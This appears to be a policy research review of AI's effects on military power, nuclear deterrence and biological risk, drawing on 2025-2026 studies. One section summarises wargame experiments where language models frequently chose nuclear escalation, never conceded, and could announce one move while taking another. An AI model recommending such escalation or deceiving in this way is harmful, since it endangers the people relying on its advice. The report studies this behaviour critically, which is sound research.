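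There is plenty of evidence for the early steps. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its staff. It grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million daily users six months later (Constantin 2026). In September, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week, about two-thirds of the three million military and civilian workers eligible to use it (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026).

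Heavy use is less common. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) puts it at only about a sixth of the workforce. Some of the work is also administrative. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using the platform to produce paperwork they owe legislators. This may save a lot of time, but it gives China no obvious reason for concern.

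Approval also takes time. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in early July (Konkel and Kelley (2026), *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work (Tucker (2026), *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

The evidence is weakest for the step from using AI to gaining an advantage from it. The Maven system provides better evidence than GenAI.mil does, because it greatly reduced the staff needed for targeting. But the war on Iran suggests that even a large gain in speed may not bring a government closer to its goals.

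### Open models spread capability

When a developer publishes a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, anyone can download them. An army can then train the model further on its own documents and run it on its own computers. It doesn't need a contract with the developer, who can't impose terms the way Anthropic tried to, or even find out what the army is doing. Safety training offers little protection because further training can remove some of it.

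Bego reports that Chinese forces have used DeepSeek, an openly released Chinese model, in experiments with autonomous drones and are integrating it across the military. This shows that open models are useful to armies, but it is weaker evidence that openness spreads capability, because China's government could have obtained a Chinese company's model anyway. ChatBIT, the Chinese army's tool based on Llama, is better evidence of that, because the capability passed from an American company to a rival's army.

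This pathway is weakest at the step from download to military use, because a model comes without drones, sensors, secure computers, military data or people who know how to combine them. An experiment also needs much more development before it becomes a weapon that works under enemy jamming. Openness probably makes the most difference to small states and armed groups that could never have trained such a model themselves, but they are also the most likely to lack these other resources.

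Keeping models and chips away from rivals also has strategic effects. When the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, China responded in part with a UN resolution criticising such controls. SIPRI's researchers found it plausible that both letting rivals have the technology and restricting it could be dangerous, and did not say which danger was greater.

Analysts also disagree about who will gain as AI spreads. Bego sees three races: to build the most advanced models, to spread AI through the economy, and to find uses for it. If investors become less willing to fund the first, cheaper open models could help smaller countries compete in the other two, and the market could have many centres of power. This forecast, from April 2026, assumes fairly steady technical progress and leaves out AGI. Three months later, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) argued in *Strategic Autonomy in the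 Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow, although slow adoption and dependence on other countries will also hold the leaders back. The disagreement is largely about whether the most advanced models will keep extending their lead over models that are merely good enough.

### Growth and science become military power

AI could also strengthen a state that never buys a military AI model. If civilian AI raises output, the government can collect more tax, spend some of it on defence and field larger or better forces. If AI speeds up research, the state may get new materials, sensors or batteries before its rivals. In Black and colleagues' scheme, the economic growth is a general effect and the larger or better forces are a military one, even though the growth helps pay for the forces.

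There is some historical precedent for civilian technology having military effects. Pruet and colleagues point to the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation that let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. The Haber–Bosch process, a way of making ammonia, reduced Germany's need for imported saltpetre to make explosives.

The size of the effect depends on how much AI raises economic growth, and economists disagree widely about this. RAND's study of AGI and Europe cites Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add a total of 1.1% to 1.6% to output over ten years, and others who expect growth of well over 10% a year. If a state with an economy of 1,000 consistently spends 3% of it on defence, its defence budget starts at 30. An extra 1.6% of output over the decade would raise that budget to about 30.5. Growth of 10% a year would raise it to about 78, more than twice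 the budget of a rival that had stayed at 30.

The case for very fast growth rests on AGI, which the study defines as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The number of workers normally limits how much an economy can produce. If machines could do all the work that people do, and more cheaply, a state could add workers as fast as it could build computers. AI could speed up research in a similar way. As an illustration rather than a prediction, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Navies would then see a century's worth of advances by 2040, long before new submarines reach the end of their planned lives.

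#### How soon?

RAND researchers estimated that AGI could arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, based on a review they finished in November 2025. They also cited a later estimate from a 2023 survey, in which the median AI researcher gave a similar milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the 2040s. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They predicted that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

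The track record favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most. But Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on a single new estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had put the chance of such a speed-up at under 4%. After such a large shift, their forecast could shift back. Governments that planned around 2030 to 2040 should at least prepare for the late 2020s.

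The early arrival of AGI would not necessarily mean early military effects. Todd also noted that AI had not yet had a large effect on output or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. The first step, from better models to a richer state, is therefore the weakest at present.

The last step is also doubtful. Some analysts expect automated research to produce "wonderweapons" that leave an enemy no time to adapt, and compare their effect to the Gulf War of 1991, when a technologically advanced coalition crushed Iraq's large army. RAND's researchers reply that very few inventions have changed the military balance so abruptly, and cite critics who note that Iraq's troops were also poorly trained and had low morale. Weapons also take time to build. Even if a model designed a better submarine in 2028, a shipyard would need years to deliver it.

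### Fear of falling behind

Competition between states can speed up even if AI has not yet made any of them richer or stronger. A government that believes a rival is close to a decisive lead may spend more, test less or try to slow the rival down. The rival may see this as hostile and do the same. Because each side acts on what it believes, a false report of a breakthrough could have the same effect as a real breakthrough.

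Officials do reason this way. Graham reported that when people called for a slowdown in AI development in September, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This is a reasonable objection if the rival would carry on regardless, but it is less convincing against a slowdown that both sides agree to and can verify.

The danger of this fear depends on how suddenly the advantage would arrive. Pruet and colleagues contrast a world where AI's benefits grow gradually with the resources behind it and one where they jump. Suppose a state would lose 20 units to retaliation if it sabotaged a rival's project. If it would lose only 5 by falling behind, sabotage makes no sense. But if the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and the state expects to lose 50 as a result, sabotage that works half the time leaves an expected loss of 45 (20 plus half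 of 50), which is slightly better than waiting. If sabotage works only a quarter of the time, the expected loss is 57.5 (20 plus three quarters of 50), and waiting is better.

This calculation matters for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal that RAND's study describes. Under it, states would deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Critics say that disabling a rival's project would be extremely difficult. If they are right, the threat would be less credible, and a frightened state might prefer to race.

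In planning, a small improvement in software could conceivably produce a sudden military advantage. Suppose a supply plan looks sound for six steps and fails at the seventh. Software that looks only six steps ahead will recommend it, so an opponent whose software looks seven steps ahead could set traps that the first side can't see. This argument is theoretical, and real wars are less orderly than the example.

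The weakest step in the argument is from fear to drastic action. Preventive wars have been rare, leaders are often cautious, and some choose to negotiate. It is also hard to say how much of the current pace of AI development comes from fear of foreign states, because companies would be competing for customers anyway.

### Military spending shapes civilian AI

Armed forces also influence civilian industry. Cold War contracts helped create Silicon Valley. Semiconductors, satellite navigation and the internet all grew out of military programmes. Bego thinks defence spending could again help new technology centres grow. Many of Israel's technology workers served in the armed forces, and its AI industry ranks seventh in the world by one measure, although the country ranks 29th in economic output and 97th in population. Ukraine hopes to build a post-war industry on its experience with drones.

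Investment in defence and dual-use technology is growing quickly from a small base. Venture-backed defence startups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024. In the EU, venture-backed investment in dual-use AI rose by around 80% between 2024 and 2025. But $7.7 billion is about a fortieth of what the American cloud companies spent on infrastructure in 2025, so defence money is unlikely to set the overall direction of AI research.

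It may have more influence on how companies behave. In 2018, after employees protested, Google limited its involvement in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the targeting system. By 2026 several large technology companies were openly taking part. Bego warns that governments and companies that depend on each other may feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush systems into use. Foreign customers may also stop trusting a supplier that seems to act for its government, which would give them a reason to build their own AI.

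### Verification and early warning

The same civilian tools could make war less likely. States sometimes attack because they misjudge what a rival is doing, which is why arms control treaties often include measures to make forces more visible. AI that analyses satellite images could help inspectors confirm that a state has kept its promises. Pruet and colleagues report that AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts, which might give diplomats more time to intervene.

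Even an accurate warning system can give more false alarms than correct warnings when the events it predicts are rare. Suppose that war breaks out on two of 100 tense borders in a year, and that a system detects 90% of wars but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the peaceful borders. It will give about two correct warnings and ten false ones. That is good enough for deciding where to send a mediator, but mobilising an army on every alarm would be disastrous.

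Verification may also work better for tanks than for AI itself. Pruet and colleagues point out that AI might expose secrets by inferring them from public information, while important research inside a data centre could be almost invisible from outside. Inspectors would need to see that kind of research to verify an agreement to slow AI development.

### General progress or military adoption?

Pruet and colleagues expect AI's largest effects on security to be indirect. They argue that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often influenced the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Their employer, OpenAI, sells general-purpose models and so has an interest in this view, but the historical argument does not depend on the company.

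Many of the security experts interviewed were more immediately concerned with how well armed forces can absorb AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on this, and compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. On this view, better models make little difference until training, procedures and buying rules change.

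The two views conflict less than they seem to, because economies also have to absorb AI. Factory owners first used electric motors just to replace a central steam engine, and gained much more once they reorganised the work. The past 18 months fit Danzig's view better, since models improved faster than almost anyone predicted while output and employment barely changed. When several states can buy similar models, the one that adapts its forces fastest should gain most in the next few years. Over decades, a large difference in economic growth would probably matter more, because a rich state can succeed despite adapting slowly, while a poor one may never be able to buy enough.

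AGI could change this if it did much of the work of adoption, such as cleaning up data and rewriting procedures. Generals and ministers would probably still have to decide whether to trust it.

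## Why is nuclear deterrence often treated separately?

Misplaced trust in AI could do the most harm in decisions about nuclear weapons. A president who relies on a faulty report of incoming missiles may start a war that kills millions within hours, which is far worse than the battle a general may lose by relying on a faulty supply plan. Black and colleagues used nuclear deterrence as their example of a domain-specific effect, though they did not explain what qualifies an issue for its own category.

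### Four tests for a separate category

A separate category has a cost, because the specialists who work on it may lose touch with everyone else. An issue should get one only if it does well on four tests:

- mechanism: AI changes the issue in a way that it does not change others;
- harm: the worst outcome is extreme or irreversible;
- institutions: particular people and organisations deal with the issue;
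- remedies: particular measures work on it that would do little about AI's other effects.

Nuclear deterrence is unusual because a state can endanger itself by improving its own forces. An army that learns to find enemy tanks is usually safer because it can destroy them, but if it learns to find enemy nuclear missiles, the enemy may fear losing them and fire first. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general who once led Project Maven, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state could cause instability merely by seeming to reduce human oversight of its nuclear decisions. Conventional forces have a weaker version of this problem, since an air force also has a reason to strike first if an enemy could destroy it on its runways.

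Nuclear deterrence passes the test of harm most easily. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral damage. A large nuclear war could pass that threshold in a day, and nobody could undo it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) contrasts nuclear use with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, but the market recovered. Engineers usually improve software by watching it fail and correcting it, but they can't do that if the first serious failure might be a nuclear war.

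Nuclear deterrence also involves distinctive institutions. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and each keeps much of its command system secret. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to Shanahan. A standards body that tests commercial models would be unlikely to get access to these systems.

The superpowers' arms race led to treaties on missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and strategic arms, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats that history as a guide for AI. Governments have begun to add promises about AI itself. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions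 to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on this in November 2024, and the UN General Assembly has since passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command.

Separate treatment can also leave gaps in the general rules. Shanahan points out that the US-led Political Declaration on military AI originally included a sentence on human control of nuclear decisions. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

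Nuclear weapons therefore pass all four tests, though more clearly on harm and institutions than on mechanism and remedies. Many of AI's possible effects on nuclear deterrence would begin in systems that nuclear specialists do not own or control.

### Three routes to nuclear risk

*Averting AI Armageddon* (Stokes, Kahl and colleagues, CNAS, 2025) examines the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia and describes three ways AI could affect nuclear risk: through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the structure of the nuclear balance, and AI-enabled conventional forces that become entangled with nuclear ones.

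Only NC3 lies wholly inside the nuclear category, because it exists to control nuclear weapons. The state that owns it can decide how much AI to allow in it. The nuclear balance can shift because of work with no nuclear purpose, such as better sonar for finding ordinary submarines, so a change in the balance may start as a general or a military effect in the RAND scheme. Entanglement starts as a military effect because, by definition, it begins with conventional forces. Both become nuclear effects only when they affect what a nuclear power can do or what it fears.

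CNAS also names three factors that determine how dangerous a use of AI is: the role of humans, how far the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. All three also apply outside nuclear weapons, so nuclear specialists can learn about them from other fields.

### Inside NC3: when is an alarm real?

Early warning is an obvious use for AI, because satellites and radars produce more data than people can analyse in the minutes available. But false alarms are an even bigger problem in nuclear early warning than in forecasting ordinary wars, because nuclear attacks are much rarer.

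The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 10 million, that the system detects 99% of real attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. In 10 million days, there will be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, which the system will almost certainly detect. The chance that an alarm is real is the rate of correct alarms divided by the rate of all alarms:

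(0.99 × 0.0000001) / (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 1%

If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, they will come about every 2,700 years instead of every 270. This is a large improvement, but there will still be about ten false alarms for each real attack, so a leader who launched on an alarm alone would be wrong about ten times out of 11.

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz note that warning systems gave other false alarms during the Cold War.

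A better warning system could also make an officer in Petrov's position less sceptical of its alarms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people made more errors of over-reliance, known as automation bias, when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a new system gives a tenth as many false alarms as the old one, but officers believe 50% of them instead of 5%. They would then believe as many false alarms as before.

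Leaders' beliefs before the alarm matter even more. If they think the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000, because a crisis is under way, the original system's alarm should make them 99% sure that the attack is real. If the true chance is only 1 in a million, the alarm is real just 9% of the time. Software can also lead them to overestimate this chance. The Soviet computer program VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, but its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. According to a US government review that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, this contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

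The usual safeguard is a second sensor of a different kind. If two independent systems with the original accuracy both raise an alarm on the same day, the chance of a real attack is about 99.9%. But if one AI model interprets the data from both sensors, the systems are no longer independent. A single error could then produce both alarms, and the chance of a real attack could be close to 1% again. This is the single point of failure that CNAS describes, and a government could introduce it by accident while trying to make its warning system more efficient.

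### The nuclear balance: finding four submarines

Shanahan regards using AI to track other states' nuclear forces continuously as especially destabilising. Missile submarines are the hardest of these forces to find, and much of their value is that an attacker would have to find all of them.

Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea and a rival has a probability p of finding each one. If the four searches are independent, the chance of finding all four is p⁴, which is 0.01% when p is 0.1 and 24% when p is 0.7. A sevenfold rise in the chance of finding one submarine therefore makes the rival about 2,400 times as likely to find them all. A navy that watched only the detection rate for individual submarines could miss how quickly its deterrent was weakening.

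The searches are unlikely to be independent. All four submarines may make the same sounds, so a method that finds one could find the others. If the correlation is perfect, the rival finds either all of them or none, and the chance of finding all four is p, which is 10% or 70%. Correlation has the largest proportional effect when detection is poor. At p = 0.1, perfect correlation makes the loss of all four 1,000 times more likely than if the searches were independent, although the average number of submarines found stays the same. The correlation can also be negative. If a rival has few search ships and must concentrate them on one submarine at a time, finding one makes it harder to find the rest.

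These numbers give small nuclear powers less protection. A country with four missile submarines may keep only one at sea, and its rival then needs to find only that one, because satellites can see the others in port.

Even a 24% chance of finding all four submarines would not tempt most leaders to attack in peacetime, because it leaves a 76% chance that at least one survives to retaliate. The attacker must also destroy the submarines it finds, along with any missiles on land. A leader who already expected to be attacked would be more tempted. The submarines' owner doesn't know its rival's p. If it fears that p has risen, it may adopt a policy of launching on warning, which would make every false alarm more dangerous.

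Submarines are also vulnerable to faster scientific progress because they take so long to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which builders formally started in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. The progress might come from civilian laboratories, in which case nuclear specialists would have no say over it.

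AI can help submarines as well as the forces hunting them. In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Johnson (2022) thought it could make launch platforms more resistant to jamming and cyberattacks, and so strengthen the ability to retaliate. It may also improve decoys and other deception, as Edward Geist has argued. Public evidence doesn't show which side will gain more.

### Entanglement with conventional forces

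Conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, radars, communications and even missiles. Suppose that in a conventional war an army uses AI to choose thousands of targets a week, and the software recommends striking a command post because it directs enemy aircraft. If the post also relays orders to nuclear forces, the enemy may conclude that an attack to disarm those forces has begun. This could happen even if the software is right about the post's role in directing aircraft, and the officers who approve the strike might never consult a nuclear specialist.

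Missiles create a similar confusion. Johnson describes China's DF-ZF, a hypersonic glide vehicle, as a prototype that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a state under attack might not know which was coming. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that such weapons use AI-enabled guidance to steer around sensors and defences. Although they are not much faster than older long-range missiles, the defender sees them later. By the commentary's estimate, they cut the time to decide from roughly 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

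Cyber operations raise the same problem. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames by Schneider and colleagues in which officers, officials and academics faced a tense crisis. In one scenario, some teams had a way to exploit a weakness in the enemy's NC3, and between 11% and 21% of those teams launched a nuclear attack. The players were human, so AI did not cause the escalation, but AI that finds software flaws quickly could give more governments such an exploit.

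Johnson's preferred remedy is to separate nuclear weapons from conventional ones as far as possible, physically and in military doctrine. This would be expensive, because governments use the same satellites and missiles for both partly to save money. A cheaper step would be to mark shared facilities in targeting software, so that a strike on one would need approval from someone who understood its nuclear role. Armies would have to do this in their conventional systems, which treaties on nuclear weapons rarely cover.

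### What language models do in simulated crises

Several researchers have placed language models in fictional nuclear crises to see what they would choose. Differences between the games explain the apparent contradictions in the results.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one action and take another. Accidents occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew about the accident.

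The tournament consisted of 21 games and 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy a whole country. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of them.

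The 95% figure means 20 games out of 21. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

Jensen and colleagues used a much larger and simpler test. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team varied which country the model was advising and how the question described the danger, then put every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

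Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision, independent of its other decisions, 47% of games of that length would include nuclear use at least once. A model that rarely recommends nuclear use in a single piece of advice can therefore have a high chance of recommending it at least once over a long crisis.

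*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a fictional country on the last move of a board game. The country was about to win or lose control of a resource, its opponent had no nuclear weapons, and the models were told that its leaders expected victory. A nuclear launch always guaranteed a win. Four models chose to launch in at least 83% of runs under every condition.

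The language of the question affected launch rates for some of the other models. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. With an English question, it launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral concerns that the question had left out. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the differences are too large to be chance.

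All three studies included GPT-5.2, which allows a rough comparison:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real nuclear power, from five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | A long crisis with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | A crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | The last move of a game against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |

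The same model thus went from almost never using nuclear weapons to almost always using them, so each of these figures mostly reflects the game rather than the model's tendency to start a nuclear war.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, reached a similar suspicion by accident. Their models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute and repeatedly avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The models also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the researchers could not tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. The researchers ran each version only a few times and propose a few hundred runs to find out.

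Another explanation is the text models learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that states publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Private doubts rarely reach the training data. They also argue that games between models show how models behave, not how human leaders would.

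That is a fair limit, but a government that uses models for advice needs to know how those models behave. The most worrying result for such a government may be inconsistency. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, only 43% of escalation questions got the same answer in all five runs. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same system the same question could therefore get opposite advice.

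The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The difference might reflect bias or real differences in doctrine, and the researchers say their design cannot distinguish the two.

Multiple-choice questions also limit models to the listed answers, while a real adviser could suggest a private message or a consultation with allies. In a small check that added "none of the above", models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. The study has no human answers for comparison, though Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Developers have since released newer models, and a defence ministry would add its own instructions and documents, so it would have to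 test the system it planned to use.

### Would leaders delegate a launch?

Sceptics answer that none of this matters much, because no leader will let a language model decide. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that politicians trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. AI is also poorly suited to the task. It has no past nuclear wars to learn from, and an enemy could try to manipulate the data. Armies want AI mainly to find small, moving targets, but they choose most nuclear targets in advance.

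The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI-related proposals from the Chinese army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about the army's priorities, but weaker evidence about its most secret systems, which it would be unlikely to advertise.

Some sceptics also doubt that AI by itself changes the point at which a state would use nuclear weapons. Johnson thought AI was unlikely to transform strategy by itself, though he expected it to reinforce the effects of other advanced weapons. For RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay ran hundreds of simulations of American nuclear strategy, including some of a war over Taiwan. A side tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the conventional war in a region, not when its survival was at stake, and nuclear use usually remained limited. Keay's exercises with human players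 produced similar results. If this is right, the threshold for nuclear use depends mainly on who is losing the conventional war, but AI could help determine which side is losing and how suddenly.

Some historical evidence counts against the sceptics. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that came close to automatic retaliation. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. In 2019 two American analysts, Lowther and McGiffin, argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own because new missiles left so little time to respond.

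A state might also delegate nuclear launch to AI to make its threats more credible, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Participants read that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version President Putin would decide, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

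Among 800 members of the British public, the automated threat raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with the other explicit threat. A second public survey with milder wording gave similar results on credibility. Among 117 British members of parliament, the estimates for the two threats were almost the same, at 39.1% and 38.5%, but they were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat. The researchers suggest that some members may have been less sure of their estimates, or thought backing down to a machine would be easier to justify.

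The evidence for an incentive to automate is therefore modest, especially among the people who would make the decision. The survey also stated that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, but a real government would struggle to prove this without revealing how the system worked. Leaders would have to risk an accident for an uncertain gain, so the sceptics are probably right that most would refuse.

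#### Influence without delegation

The best reply to the sceptics is that AI can influence the final decision even if a human makes it. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody was giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models were already advising human strategists. Shanahan is more worried about what happens before the decision. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal launch decisions, but he considered it almost certain that AI would enter surrounding systems, such as intelligence sensors and conventional planning tools.

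Suppose an analyst reports, with low confidence, that a rival may be preparing its missiles. A language model shortens this for a daily summary and omits the confidence level. Another program counts the summary as a separate report and raises the threat level, and a planning tool then recommends moving bombers. Each error is small, and the president may not know that AI had any part in the advice. None of this would break a promise to keep humans in control of the launch.

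Johnson wrote a longer fictional case, in which a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese sea drone. American and Chinese advisory systems interpret each other's precautions as preparations for an attack. Within 90 minutes, the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. Leaders approve each step themselves. The story shows how the process could work but doesn't establish how likely it is, and it depends on leaders accepting advice very quickly.

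Whether they would do so depends partly on training. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US military cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Everyone tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. This is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers answering a survey, and identifying a target is much easier than judging whether a nuclear war has begun.

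Distrusting a computer can also be deadly. In 1988 the computer system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. So although Petrov was right to doubt his computer, a rule that humans should always overrule machines would not be safe either.

Shanahan proposes a more practical rule that would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear plans. A leader could then ask how much of the advice came from a model and whether anyone had checked it. This would work best well before a crisis, because nobody will have time for such questions once missiles have been launched.

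### Uses that could make nuclear war less likely

AI could also reduce nuclear risk. Better warning systems might give leaders more time and reassure them that they would notice a real attack. Software could search a country's own command system for weaknesses before an enemy found them. AI could make warheads safer and more reliable, and robots could help guard their storage sites. These last uses are attractive because they protect the weapons without making them more threatening.

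Simulation may also help. Keay argues that AI's main value is to explore many ways a crisis could develop, since strategists have only a few real crises to study. A planner could look for situations in which both sides tend to escalate and change the plan to avoid them. The experiments with GPT-5.2 suggest that the results could depend on a deadline or an instruction the planner hardly noticed, so it would be sensible to vary such details before trusting any pattern.

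Verification of arms control has perhaps the greatest potential, but software that helps inspectors count missile launchers in satellite images could also help an attacker destroy them. However, an inspector only has to count the launchers from time to time, while an attacker has to know where all of them are at the same moment. Nuclear powers could therefore agree to share occasional images and not to track each other's launchers continuously. Compliance with the limit on tracking would be hard to prove, since a state could analyse its own satellite data in secret.

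## Do biological, cyber and space risks need categories of their own?

Nuclear weapons have a separate category because they pass four tests, which concern mechanism, harm, institutions and remedies. Biology does nearly as well on these tests, cyberspace does less well, and outer space does worst.

| Test | Biology | Cyberspace | Outer space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Partly: AI may give small groups knowledge that used to take years of training | Yes: AI can be the attacker's tool, the defender's tool and the target | Weakly: AI mostly improves services that satellites already provide |
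| Harm | Yes: a pandemic could kill millions | Sometimes: engineers can repair most damage, but an attack on hospitals or power supplies can kill | Sometimes: debris can make orbits dangerous for decades |
| Institutions | Yes: health agencies, laboratories, DNA suppliers | Partly: security agencies exist, but everyone who runs software has a share of the work | Yes: space agencies, military space commands, satellite operators |
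| Remedies | Yes: checks on DNA orders, laboratory rules, vaccines | Partly: software updates fix many flaws, but AI systems also need protections of their own | Few that are specific to AI |
| Separate category? | Yes | Yes, in two parts | Only for effects that happen in orbit |

### Biology

Most of AI's effects on biological risk would not count as military, even if the result were worse than a war. Nine governments control all the world's nuclear weapons, but a biological attack could also come from terrorists or even individuals, because spreading a contagious disease doesn't require an army. Much of the worry about AI concerns these non-state attackers. The AI involved is civilian too, consisting of commercial language models and specialised research tools built for purposes such as designing medicines.

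Civilian organisations, rather than defence ministries, also run almost all of the remedies. Chin breaks the danger into a hazard (a model with the relevant capabilities), an event (the release of a harmful agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). Developers can limit what a model will help with. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and orders, and laboratories can control who uses their equipment. If these measures fail, health agencies have to detect the outbreak and treat the sick.

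#### How much does AI help a novice?

The evidence suggests that AI helps more with information than with practical work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think tank report drawing on workshops with more than 300 people, concluded that models can meaningfully reduce the information barrier, but that significant barriers remain in laboratory work, skills learned only by practice, and getting materials. In September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons.

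Both are general judgements, and models have improved a good deal since. A controlled trial would be more informative. It could give harmless laboratory tasks to two groups of novices and let only one group use a model. Written tests are a poor substitute because a novice may answer every question correctly with a model's help and still fail at the laboratory work.

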